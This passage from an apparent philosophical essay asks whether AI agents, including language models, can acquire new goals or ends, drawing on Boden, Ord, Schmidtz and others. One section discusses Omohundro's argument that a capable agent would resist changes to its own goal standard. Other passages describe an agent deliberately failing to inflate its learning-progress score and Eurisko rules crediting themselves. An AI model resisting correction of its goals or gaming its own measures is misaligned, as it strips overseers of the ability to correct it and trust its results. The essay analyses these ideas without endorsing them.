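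Boden concluded that Pattee and Cariani were right about pure simulations but wrong about AI in general, since this circuit had become sensitive to radio waves without anyone planning it. But she considered the success limited because it depended on too many accidents for anyone to repeat it deliberately, so she accepted that doubt about non-accidental transformation in AI "still stands". Her examples of these accidents were a nearby PC monitor, the order in which the computer had set the switches, and a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in. Bird and Layzell, however, report the switches and the soldering iron in connection with other circuits, which did oscillate. Some of those stopped when somebody unplugged the iron.

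Bird and Layzell are closer to Pattee and Cariani than Boden's use of their work suggests. They argue that nobody could, in practice, simulate the evolution of a new sensor, because the programmer would have to write down how each stimulus affects each component. In their view, a device can grow a new sensor only if it is in the physical world, its parts have no fixed function, and those parts are sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. A language model running on ordinary digital chips will not grow a new sensor such as an aerial, because engineers design these chips to fail the last two conditions so that a stray radio wave does not change the result of a calculation.

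An agent may not need to build its own instruments, because it can use ones that other people have built. An agent that can read a thermometer over a network can test whether a cup is warm, even if its designers never thought about temperature. Cariani's account allows for this, since the program is then in contact with the world outside its symbols. But the argument then applies only to programs that nobody connects to anything new.

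The radio also had no new goal. Layzell's algorithm still scored circuits by the strength of their output and how close its frequency was to 25,000 cycles a second. Receiving radio waves was a new way to score highly by the same standard.

### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a case that does not depend on sensors. They start from "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers a creature, for good or ill. A step lets a creature climb, and a locked door keeps it out. An engine block is part of a car, but people can also use it as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody could complete this list or deduce one use from another. The block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, but you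 cannot tell from its weight whether it has the hard, sharp corners needed to crack a coconut.

Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from an "ontology", the set of objects, properties and relations it starts with. It can deduce that the block will open a coconut if its ontology includes the facts that the block has sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit sharp corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But then the use was already implicit in what the programmer wrote. They compare this to building with Lego, where the possible constructions are endless but all follow from the way the bricks fit together. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore those rules, and then nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

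They think robots are no better off. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would have no way of knowing that these properties matter and that the block's move to the left does not. If the solution requires several such discoveries in a row, the robot gets no sign that it is getting closer and can succeed only by "blind luck". They make a similar argument about neural networks. A network may find patterns nobody described to it, but its designers still chose the data and the function that training maximises.

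This view rests on Roli and colleagues' claim that a system must want something to have a goal, and must have needs to want something. An organism has needs because it has to keep producing and repairing its own parts, so some things are good for it and others bad. An algorithm has no such needs, so nothing is good or bad for it. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) similarly argues that living systems can set their own intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves.

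Roli and colleagues wrote that no action of an AI agent comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a language model has plenty of such history, in the weights it learned during training and in the text it is currently working on. This is a fair answer to that statement, but it does not address the main claim, because a model does not have to do anything to keep the weights that record its past in existence.

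A more serious problem is that "no algorithm can find a new use" does not follow from "nobody can list all the uses". Perhaps no program could find every use of an engine block, but no organism could either. To find one use that nobody had listed, a program needs only a way of trying things and a way of recognising success. The robot in the example has both if it can move around and tell when the coconut is open. The remaining claim is that the search would take too long, which will depend on the robot and the problem.

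Layzell's radio is nearly a counterexample. The genetic algorithm was an ordinary program with a fixed scoring rule. The tracks on the board were there to connect components, but the algorithm arrived at a circuit that used them as an aerial. Roli and colleagues describe jury-rigging in much the same way, as using properties of an object that are unrelated to its known function. They could object that the algorithm stumbled on the aerial without understanding it, but they credit even bacteria with some ability to improvise. They also say that variation and selection can preserve an organism's useful discoveries, which is how the algorithm preserved the aerial.

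Their claim about wanting still holds, since nothing was good or bad for the algorithm. But by this standard no artificial agent has ever had a goal, even "lift the red ball", which is a stronger conclusion than the second view needs. Colas and colleagues require only a representation of the goal and a test for whether it has been achieved, and an agent without needs can have both. Someone who accepts this definition can agree with Roli and colleagues about organisms and still ask which new goals an algorithm could acquire.

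### Between the examples, past them and off the line

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi make the argument about language models in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its developers first train it to match human writing. An agent built on such a model chooses its actions in the same way, by predicting what would come next. Franceschelli and Musolesi infer that such an agent can combine and explore but cannot break with the existing human understanding of a subject. In their terms, it interpolates and extrapolates but does not "hyperpolate".

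In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), Toby Ord, the philosopher who coined the word "hyperpolation", treats examples as points in a space. Suppose the examples are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), all on one line. Estimating a value at (3, 0), between the examples, is interpolation. Estimating one at (9, 0), past the examples but on the same line, is extrapolation. Estimating one at (3, 1), off the line, is hyperpolation. More generally, interpolation stays within the convex hull of the examples, the set of all their weighted averages. Extrapolation leaves the convex hull but stays within the affine hull, the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the examples. Hyperpolation leaves both hulls.

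Ord shows that one can sometimes do better than guess, even when no example has a different value in the new dimension. Suppose scientists measure a curve and find that it fits f(x) = √(x² + 1). They might suspect that the 1 is really the square of a second quantity, y, which happened to equal 1 in all their measurements. That gives f(x, y) = √(x² + y²), which describes a cone. At (3, 4) the cone has a height of 5, whereas assuming that y makes no difference would give √10, or about 3.16. The measurements do not prove that the cone is right, but it is simpler than the original curve because it has no arbitrary constant. Ord suggests that people reason this way when they see a curved patch of lamplight on a wall and picture the cone of light that fills the room.

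Like Ord, Franceschelli and Musolesi connect hyperpolation with Boden's transformational creativity, which can add a dimension to a space. They accept that agents already produce work that is new, valuable and surprising, including a formula in theoretical physics that the language model GPT-5.2 derived. But they class the formula as extrapolation, because the model generalised a pattern it found in a set of expressions. In their view, transformation would require something like a new programming paradigm or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

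### Whether a model of human text must stay inside it

The fact that a language model samples from a distribution over human text does not show that it cannot originate a new kind of goal. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability. Some sampling methods discard the least likely words, which makes certain texts impossible. Without such a cut-off, any text might appear, including the definition of a concept that nobody has ever had, though the probability may be hopelessly small. If a definition has 20 words and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1, the chance of getting the whole definition is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

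Familiar words can also express unfamiliar ideas. Ord points out that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the ideas in the Bible. He compares this to genetics, where small changes to strings of DNA eventually produced eyes and wings, which were nothing like an average of earlier bodies. Similarly, rearranging old words can produce an idea that does not lie between or beyond old ideas in any familiar direction. Ord's argument counts against Franceschelli and Musolesi's inference, although they took their central term from the same essay.

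The geometry also gives less support than it seems to. If we add an example at (2, 0.01) to those on the line, the affine hull becomes the whole plane. The point (3, 1) then changes from hyperpolation to extrapolation, although the new example is so close to the line that we have learned very little about that point. Once a set of examples spreads even slightly in every dimension, nothing counts as hyperpolation by the strict definition. Strict interpolation is also rare when there are many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) showed that, as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a new item falls within the convex hull of the examples shrinks towards zero unless the number of examples grows exponentially, so by that measure even an ordinary new photograph of a cat is an extrapolation.

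Ord deals with part of this by allowing the examples to lie on a curved surface within a larger space. But somebody still has to choose the space and the surface, and there is no agreed set of coordinates for ideas. Until then, "language models do not hyperpolate" is a judgement that their output seems derivative, expressed in geometrical terms. That judgement may well have been right about the models Ord had seen in 2024, but it does not follow from how they work.

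Models can also learn to hyperpolate in some cases. Ord's example is software that takes a single photograph and generates the next few seconds as a film. The photograph contains no information about change over time, so time is a new dimension. The software can add it because it was trained on films, which show how still images continue. Human writing likewise contains many accounts of people dropping an assumption or turning a constant into a variable, as Kekulé and the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did. A model trained on these accounts might learn the general method and apply it to a new subject. Ord was more cautious, suggesting that it may work better to train specialised systems for particular kinds of hyperpolation.

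### What reinforcement changes

Franceschelli and Musolesi weaken their case with an exception. They say that a model cannot choose an action that breaks with existing understanding "unless fine-tuning has pushed" it away from the human pattern. Fine-tuning is further training after the model has learned to predict text, and developers now commonly do it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the score comes from running a program or checking a proof, an attempt can succeed without resembling anything a person would have written.

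Ord's discussion of evolution helps show what this adds. Evolution needs a way to specify new bodies, which mutation provides, and a way to find out whether they are any good, which survival provides. A language model can already specify new ideas, because it can write any string of words. But if it has only learned to imitate, it has no way to find out which unfamiliar strings are any good. Reinforcement provides one, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

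In the example of the 20-word definition, suppose training raises the probability of each word from 0.1 to 0.8. The chance of producing the whole definition is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1 in 87. But training can reward only what the model produces, and at the original odds a billion attempts would almost certainly all fail, leaving nothing to reinforce. If the task breaks into four stages of five words each, and something can score every stage, the model needs about 100,000 attempts per stage, or 400,000 in all. Ord thinks people often reach distant ideas this way, through small steps that they test as they go. Reinforcement therefore helps most where partial success is recognisable, which it was not for Roli and colleagues' robot.

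An agent trained by reinforcement learning still depends on people, because its developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule. It might learn to reach a goal even if no human text explains how, but the goal would still be one its developers rewarded.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ord cited "the apparent lack of *any* examples" of new results from such models in mathematics or science as suggestive evidence that they could not hyperpolate. That evidence no longer holds, because there are now examples in both. One is GPT-5.2's formula in physics. A far more famous one is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found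 the proof with the company's language model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The result is particularly awkward for Roli and colleagues, who used mathematics as an example of what algorithms cannot do. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, describing mathematics as stumbling around a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. They concluded that such insights are not algorithmic. If the proof needed insights of this kind, either Claude had some of them or Alpöge supplied them all. Alpöge's remark about being outpaced suggests that the guidance did not supply every insight, but it does not show who had which idea.

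Franceschelli and Musolesi could reply more easily, because they already allowed that language models can prove new theorems from established premises and denied only that models can formulate original premises. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds no premises to mathematics. But no other proof does either, even when human mathematicians invented whole new theories to reach it. If deduction from accepted axioms can never be transformational, then very little great mathematics is transformational.

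A better question is whether the proof needed new concepts, and its correctness does not settle that. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The check shows only that each line follows from earlier ones, so a proof built from familiar techniques would pass as readily as one built on a new idea. Asking whether the proof's definitions are new combinations of old terms does not help either, because every definition in Lean builds on earlier ones. The test is whether the proof introduces objects that number theorists did not have before and whether they find those objects useful for other problems.

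Even if it does, the proof is more relevant to means than to ends. Riemann posed the problem in the nineteenth century, and generations of mathematicians had wanted a solution. Claude may have chosen many of the intermediate results to aim for on the way to the proof. Those would be new goals for it, each with an excellent test, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. But Lean could already express all of them, so choosing them meant exploring an existing goal space. They were also instrumental, because they were meant to help prove a statement that people had chosen.

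## Third view: a new goal is not a new end while the standard that selects it is fixed

On the third view, all the goals that an autotelic agent sets itself are instrumental, like the intermediate results in a proof. The agent may come up with a goal that nobody foresaw, and may even have needed a new primitive to state it. But it adopts the goal because the goal scores well on a standard that a designer built in and that has not changed.

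Unlike supporters of the second view, those who hold this view can therefore accept that the agent in the room has transformed its goal space by acquiring a test for symmetry. They deny only that the agent now wants anything new for its own sake.

### The argument

At any time t, an autotelic agent has a goal space, G, and a record, h, of what it has tried so far. Its evaluation standard, E, gives every goal a score in the light of that record, and the agent picks the goal with the highest score:

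next goal = the g in Gₜ for which E(g, hₜ) is highest

G and h carry a subscript because they change as the agent learns. E has none. The argument then takes four steps:

1. The agent takes up a goal only because the goal scores highest on E, and drops it when another goal scores higher.
2. If an agent holds a goal only because it serves something else, and only for as long as it does, the goal is instrumental.
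3. So all the agent's goals are instrumental to a high score on E.
4. Nothing the agent does changes E, so the agent never gains a new end.

Suppose E is learning progress, and the agent has recently acquired its test for symmetry. Its success rate at making the room symmetrical rises from 0.40 to 0.55, a progress of 0.15. Progress on its next-best goal, pushing the yellow chair, is only 0.06, so it keeps practising symmetry. Some thousands of attempts later, its success rate settles at 0.98 and its progress falls to zero. Even a goal with progress of 0.01 now scores higher, so the agent stops arranging the room, although it can make it symmetrical almost whenever it tries. Someone who wanted the room symmetrical would put up with the practice for the sake of the room, and would keep arranging it after learning how.

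*On the Creativity of AI Agents* makes a related criticism of curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning. It calls them a "synthetic" version of intrinsic motivation because they only give the agent an incentive to find solutions with certain useful features, such as lying in a region it has rarely explored. Psychologists of creativity use the term to mean interest in the task itself, which can lead people to reframe a task so that they enjoy it more. The paper raises a concern about giving agents this kind of motivation, since a task that an agent enjoyed might be useless to everyone else.

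### Pursuing a standard or only being subject to it

The weak point is the word "because" in the second step. An agent might pursue learning progress as an outcome, planning its actions to get more of it. Such an agent would discover that it can make more progress by first failing on purpose. It could fail 20 attempts at symmetry and succeed at the next 20, so that its measured success rose from 0 to 1, and then repeat this. For this agent, symmetry really would be a means to learning progress.

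In the usual autotelic agent, by contrast, learning progress determines which goal the agent practises, but the reward during the attempt comes from the goal's own test, so the agent has no incentive to fail. While it is arranging the chairs, it acts just like an agent whose only end is a symmetrical room.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, points out that an organism whose only instinct was to replicate would be bad at replicating, and that organisms do better if they also want to eat, have sex and survive. Replication explains why an animal gets hungry, but the hungry animal wants food. In the same way, learning progress could explain why the agent pursues symmetry without being what the agent wants.

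The account of desire in Fehige (2001), *Instrumentalism*, supports this reading. Roughly, something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. A mother who cares about her children's happiness is delighted by the thought that they will be happy. Her delight makes this a desire, but what she desires is their happiness, not her own delight. Someone might also be thrilled by news only because it will help bring about something else she cares about, but Fehige treats this as a separate, problematic case. So an inner quantity can determine which things an agent wants without itself being what the agent wants.

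A defender of the argument can point to the rest of the second step, "only for as long as it does". The agent does drop symmetry when progress stops, whether or not the room is symmetrical. Hunger is also temporary, but it ends because the animal has eaten. This defence shows that an agent driven by learning progress has no lasting attachment to any of its goals. But the agent may have no lasting attachment to learning progress either, and so no lasting end at all.

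In the claim that E is fixed, E has to mean the standard that the agent applies at a given time, which could in principle be different later. An agent might follow learning progress for 100 days and from then on prefer symmetrical rooms to everything else. A single rule, written before it was switched on, would cover its whole life, but on day 101 it would plainly care about something different. If E meant the complete rule behind everything an agent ever does, E would be fixed in every agent by definition. It would presumably be fixed in people as well, since their brains follow some laws of learning, and the argument would prove that nobody has ever acquired a new end.

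### Who judges a change of standard?

Geraint Wiggins's framework uses the same standard, E, to evaluate both individual finds and changes to the rules. If nothing in the current space has value under E, the system is in a state he called "conceptual uninspiration". An agent that selects goals by learning progress reaches this state once it has mastered all 60 of its goals.

Geraint Wiggins thought such a system would have to change R or E, or else stumble on something outside its space, but he left open how it should change R or E. If the agent changes R and so acquires symmetry, supporters of the third view will say it has only found more material for the old standard. Changing E could give the agent a new end, since it might come to prefer a tidy room to learning anything, but its old standard gives it no reason to make that change.

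Kyle Jennings, who used the same framework, held that a program must make such changes to be regarded as more than an extension of its programmer's creativity. Jennings compared a program with fixed standards to an apprentice who slavishly follows the master's taste. To have "creative autonomy", a program must be able to evaluate a work without asking anybody, and must start and guide changes to its standards without being told when or how. Neither the evaluations nor the changes may be purely random. An agent driven by learning progress meets the condition on evaluation but never changes its standard.

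Jennings sketched a program that might do so. It starts with no taste of its own and rates works by combining the opinions of several critics, which it has learned to predict. It also has a built-in need for self-confidence, maintained partly by remembering past successes. Suppose it remembers four works that it rates at 0.9 each, and this need allows their average to drop by at most 0.05. A critic it admires turns against one of them, lowering that work's rating to 0.3, which would bring the average down to 0.75. The program has to represent the critic's opinion accurately, so it can't ignore the change. Instead it adds a standard of its own, one it did not copy directly from any critic. The new standard raises the work's rating to 0.7 and the average to 0.85, which is within the limit.

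The program will use its new taste to judge other people's work as well as its own, which may do nothing for its confidence. So the taste does not merely serve the need for self-confidence, even though that need has stayed the same throughout. Saying that it does is like saying that a hungry animal wants to replicate. Jennings was more worried about manipulation, because a lone critic could steer the program towards almost any taste by praising and condemning its work at the right moments. This would be much harder with many critics, and Jennings suggested that the ultimate standard might emerge from the interactions between them. That idea remained untested, and Jennings conceded that being free from manipulation is not the same as acting with a purpose.

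A program that can change its standards still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) calls this difficulty the "verifier gap", a verifier being whatever checks a system's results. Part of the difficulty is only delay. A drug may need years of trials, but the researchers know from the start what would count as success. The deeper problem is that the standard needed to show a new concept's value may depend on the concept itself. In one of the paper's examples, the value of entropy became clear through theories and technologies that became valuable only because people had the concept.

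Goals can fall into the same gap. Suppose a second agent moves into the room, and the first acquires a test for whether the two of them have equal numbers of blocks. The first agent succeeds at sharing out the blocks on its first attempt and every later one, so it makes no learning progress and drops the goal. An agent that cared about being trusted would keep it. More practice won't change the first agent's decision, because dropping the goal is correct by the standard of learning progress.

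Cao and Yang considered whether curiosity could close the gap. In the version they discuss, an agent receives a reward whenever it finds a shorter description of its experience. If the notion of symmetry shortens the description of everything the agent has seen from 1,000 bits to 900, the agent receives a reward of 100. Of the theories they compare, they think this one comes closest to rewarding a change of concepts itself. But the reduction is measured against the agent's current stream of experience and its current idea of what can be compressed, so the agent receives no reward for a concept's usefulness in tasks it cannot yet express.

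They recommend evaluators that develop along with the concepts they judge, and populations of explorers that keep apparently useless concepts until a use turns up. But each new evaluator has to be approved by some standard. Under the old standard, only changes that serve it will pass, while under the new one nearly anything will, since most standards come out well when judged by themselves. The discovery program Eurisko, which could revise its own rules for deciding what was worth pursuing, had something like this problem when some of its rules began assigning credit to themselves. Keeping every concept for later avoids both problems, but then the outcome depends on which uses happen to turn up.

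### A ladder of autonomy

Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of their own framework they can change:

| Level | What the system can change | Where its standard comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | its answer | people or outside tests judge the result | ordinary chat assistants |
| L1 | its answer, over many rounds of feedback | a fixed checker | coding agents with tests, theorem provers with a proof checker |
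| L2 | also some of the terms in which it searches | benchmarks, simulators or people's objectives | DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its programs into reusable functions |
| L3 | its terms and its standard | the system builds and revises it | none, as of July 2026 |

The levels do not measure how difficult or important a system's work is. A system that proved a famous theorem by submitting attempts to a proof checker would still be at L1. An agent that built itself a test for symmetry, but still used learning progress as its standard, would be at L2.

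L3 requires two abilities that need not go together. Suppose the agent in the room keeps its original 60 goals but stops choosing among them by learning progress, and comes to prefer goals involving the book, however well it already performs them. It falls short of L3 because its vocabulary has not grown, but on the third view it has a better claim to a new end than the agent with the symmetry test. Cao and Yang's map of existing systems has a place for this case because it puts autonomy over vocabulary and autonomy over standards on separate axes. Most current systems lie near the bottom edge of the map, where the standard is fixed.

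### Reasoning about ends

Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether people can reason their way to new ends. Fehige defines instrumentalism as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends cannot. The third view is instead about whether an agent can acquire new ends, rational or not. A wiring fault, for example, could give an agent a new end. But both positions assume that every chain of reasons stops at something the agent was simply given, so the replies to one are relevant to the other.

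Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, rejected instrumentalism outright in 1962. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Which road is shortest is a question of fact, and a decision becomes practical only when taking that road would mean sacrificing something else one cares about. The agent in the room faces such a decision if it wants both a symmetrical room and the blue chair by the door. It might satisfy both wants by putting a second chair on the other side of the door. In Boden's terms this is combination, because it joins two ends the agent already had.

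Kolnai's position doesn't defeat the argument. If the agent settles conflicts with fixed weights, say 0.6 for symmetry and 0.4 for the chair, those weights are part of E and have not changed. His position would threaten the argument only if deliberating could change the weights, so that the agent finished caring more about the chair than it had at the start.

Often an end is too vague to weigh. People who want a good holiday have to work out what a good holiday would be for them before they can look for ways to get it. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher David Wiggins (1980) found in Aristotle two ways that something can relate to an end. A means brings the end about, as a cloak keeps out the cold or a drug relieves pain. A constituent is part of achieving the end, as a walk in the hills might be part of a good holiday. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle regarded finding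 and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, and so a matter for practical wisdom.

Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks this gets Aristotle wrong. She argues that people can reflect on their ends, but that Aristotle limits deliberation to what is in our power. On his account, our ends are not in our power, because they come from nature and not from individual choice. If she is right, Aristotle's position was close to the third view, with nature in place of the designer.

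*Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) treats specification as a form of reasoning distinct from applying a rule by deduction and from finding means. People can specify their ends because the ends they start with are not absolute and need not cover every conceivable act. For example, "keep the room tidy" might become "keep the room symmetrical, except while somebody is using a chair". The second version is neither a logical consequence of the first nor a means to it. Richardson's Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), had already extended this account to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake. The later chapter *Ultimate ends* uses examples to show how somebody could rationally specify and adopt one.

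Specification usually resembles exploration, because the vague end allows a range of more specific ends and the agent looks for a suitable one among them. Specification may depend on a transformation if the agent needs a new test to state the more specific end, as it would here for symmetry.

Whether specification defeats the argument depends on what kind of standard E is. Learning progress is a formula that returns a number for every goal, so there is nothing left to specify. But a designer might instead tell a language model to choose whichever goal is most interesting. If the agent treats its past verdicts as precedents, two copies with the same instruction could have very different ideas of "interesting" after a year. Only the wording of their standard would be fixed, and the fourth step of the argument would fail. One could save the step by counting the precedents as part of the record,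 h, so that E stays the same, but that would again turn E into the complete rule behind everything the agent does.

### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

Schmidtz disputes the second step. He describes Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier aim a "maieutic" end (from the Greek for midwifery), which is an end people achieve by coming to have other ends. Kate chose surgery to have a career, but it doesn't follow that she pursues it for that reason.

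Schmidtz argues that the reason for choosing something as an end in itself can differ from the reason for pursuing it. For example, he may have cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a university post. If that had to remain his only reason for writing, he couldn't still want to write after he retired, which is hard to believe. One might object that choosing something as an end in itself means judging it good in itself, so the two reasons must be the same. Schmidtz replies that this is a question about human psychology and can't be settled by definition.

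Another objection is that Kate's wish for a career persists in the background, so surgery still serves it. Schmidtz answers that she can value having a career without still pursuing one. The owner of a parked car values it all the time, but has to run after it only if the brake fails. If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon purely for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But she achieves the goal of settling on a career once she has one, and she still has a reason to continue in it.

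Kate's choice is exploratory in Boden's sense, because surgery was already among the careers her society offered and she could have described it as a goal before she wanted it. An agent can therefore gain a new end without any change to its goal space. It can also gain a new goal, such as symmetry, while keeping the same ends.

Schmidtz's distinction defeats the second step as a general principle. It is less help with the ordinary autotelic agent, because learning progress continues to decide which goals that agent keeps. Kate would be in a similar position if she lost interest in surgery as soon as she became good at it. A small design change would make the agent more like her. Learning progress could decide which goals the agent takes up, while any goal it had practised 10,000 times went onto a permanent list that it would pursue regardless of progress. This agent would still keep the room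 symmetrical at a success rate of 0.98. The standard by which it adopts goals would still be fixed, but it would no longer be arranging the chairs for the sake of learning progress.

Harry Frankfurt argued that people cannot ask what they should care about unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz accepts a version of this, but says that an agent's starting point can be left behind, like a launching pad. In his main example, people begin with a bare desire to survive. They look for things to live for, because without them the desire would weaken, and they come to want to survive for the sake of what they have found. They now have a reason for each end, though the reasons form a circle. Schmidtz denies that the circle is vicious, since its links are empirical claims, such as that having something to live for helps people to survive.

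Kate at least knew roughly what surgeons do and why it matters. The philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who try to acquire a value they do not yet grasp, such as a student who takes a music course in the hope of coming to love classical music. She can't yet give the beauty of the music as her reason, because she hardly hears it. But if she only wanted a good grade, she would have no reason to listen more closely than the exam required. Callard calls this aspiration and argues that the student acts on a partial grasp of a value she will understand properly only later. Similarly, Schmidtz argues that people sometimes choose a career partly because they want to become wholehearted about the work.

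This reply comes closest of them all to transformation. The student learns to distinguish performances that used to sound the same to her, and she comes to care about the difference. She also has to act before she can judge by her own standard whether it was worth it, as in the verifier gap. If Callard is right, people can cross this gap, so the argument does not apply to every possible agent.

It is less clear how to build an agent that aspires. A designer could have it pursue whatever experts value until it understood for itself why those things are valuable, but while it deferred to the experts, deference would be its fixed standard. To move beyond that standard, the agent would have to become able to disagree with them about music for musical reasons.

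### Why an agent might protect its standard

In the argument so far, E stays fixed because the agent has no means of changing it. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable agent would want to keep it fixed, because it can judge the consequences of a proposed change only by its present standard. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books. If somebody altered it to enjoy burning them, it would go on to destroy books. That outcome is terrible by its present standard, so it would try to prevent the alteration.

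Suppose the agent in the room could plan a year ahead. If it keeps learning progress as its standard, it expects its success rates to rise by a total of 12 across all its goals. If it switches to valuing symmetrical rooms above everything else, it expects a rise of only 1, because it will soon master the task, but the room will be symmetrical on 300 more days. Its present standard counts only the rise in success rates, so it keeps learning progress, even though it would approve of the switch after making it.

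Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, is a strict example of this reasoning. As Cao and Yang describe it, the machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial according to its existing utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes.

Omohundro's conclusion assumes that the agent can foresee how a new standard would change its behaviour, and that it compares whole futures by its present standard. The ordinary autotelic agent does neither. It uses learning progress only to pick its next goal, so it would neither resist a new standard nor look for one.

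The standard must also be about more than the agent's own satisfaction. An agent that only wanted to score well on whatever standard it had at the time would exchange its standard for an easier one. Schmidtz illustrates the difference with Ulysses, who ties himself to the mast because the Sirens would destroy his desire to survive, and he wants to survive however he feels later. If the Sirens threatened only his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else.

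Even when these assumptions hold, an agent has reason to resist only changes that look bad by its present standard. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge to make its threats credible and so deter attacks. The agent would adopt this new end for the sake of its old ones, as Kate did, and might then take revenge even when doing so served none of them.

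Aspiration is harder to reconcile with Omohundro's reasoning. If the student expects loving music to take time she now wants for tennis, and she judges the course only by what she values today, she may have to turn it down. But many people in her position take the course. Either they do not judge their futures as Omohundro assumed, or their present standards already give some weight to ends they do not yet have.

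## Fourth view: agents can be built to revise their own goal spaces

Supporters of the fourth view treat revising a goal space as an engineering problem. They can start from Boden, who agreed that a computer only ever follows its program but pointed out that "the program may include rules for changing itself". Genetic algorithms work this way, and by the early 1990s one had evolved a program that could sort numbers. Boden added that biological evolution transformed animals' bodies through many small changes, few if any of which would count as transformations by themselves. A goal space might likewise change beyond recognition without any single dramatic revision.

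The sorting program, though, evolved because a programmer wanted sorted numbers. An agent that revised its own goal space would have to notice that its goals were no longer enough, produce a goal from outside the space, judge whether that goal was worth having, and change R, T or E accordingly. Researchers have built systems that do each of these things, but people have usually had to help with at least one.

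### Noticing that the goals have run out

Suppose the agent in the room has mastered all 60 of its goals. Its success rates have stopped rising, so every goal scores zero on learning progress. The agent can easily detect this, but it also needs to identify the cause, because different causes need different repairs. Geraint Wiggins distinguished three kinds of "uninspiration".

In generative uninspiration, the space still contains something of value, but the agent's search procedure, T, doesn't find it. An agent that can change only colours and objects will find no new goals after the 20 "touch" goals, although it has never tried to lift or push anything. It should change T, but Wiggins noticed that to do so in a useful direction, it needs an example of what it has been missing. It can get one by luck, from a person, or by checking the whole space, which is feasible with 60 goals but not with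 a quintillion.

An agent that has mastered every goal in its space is in what Wiggins called conceptual uninspiration, because the space has nothing of value left. Wiggins took this as a sign of bad design, since rules that exclude everything worth finding have little point. But an agent that follows learning progress reaches this state by mastering its goals.

In hopeless uninspiration, no goal has any value, inside the space or outside it. If somebody switched off the agent's ability to learn, for example, no goal could bring progress, and only the designer could help. The agent's scores are all zero both here and in conceptual uninspiration, so it has to try some goals from outside the space to tell the two apart.

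Failure can also prompt a revision. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) surveys robots and programs that improvise when they get stuck. In its running example, a robot has to leave a small room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box onto an empty square but has no concept of pressing the switch, so it stays stuck unless it discovers that it can push the box onto the switch. Gizzi and colleagues use Boden's three kinds of creativity as three ways an agent can expand its stock of states and actions in such cases.

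The robot's goal stays the same throughout, so the new concept is easy to judge by whether the robot gets out with the lights off. The agent in the room has no such check, because it has already achieved everything it could aim at. Still, the robot gains the concept of a pressed switch, which it could aim at in future. Solving a problem somebody else set can therefore enlarge a goal space as a side effect.

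Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher proposed surprise as the trigger in their 2015 paper on specific curiosity, and in 2016 they applied the idea to recipes. Their system learned from existing recipes which features to expect together. When it found an unlikely combination, it changed its design goals to explore that part of the space. Such a system can change its goals before it runs out of things to do. But Grace and Maher chose how to represent a recipe and how to measure surprise, and neither changed. The system could adopt the goal of designing a dish around two ingredients that rarely go together, but it could not adopt a goal about how the dish looked on the plate if its recipes contained nothing about that.

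### Trying out goals from outside the space

The agent in the room now needs candidates. Suppose its designer lets it write tests as short programs that read the objects' positions. It gives each new goal a trial of 200 attempts and compares its success rate in the two halves:

| Candidate goal | First 100 attempts | Second 100 attempts | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the room symmetrical | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
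| Line up all the balls along one wall | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Lift a white cup (there are none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Have twenty objects in the room (there always are) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

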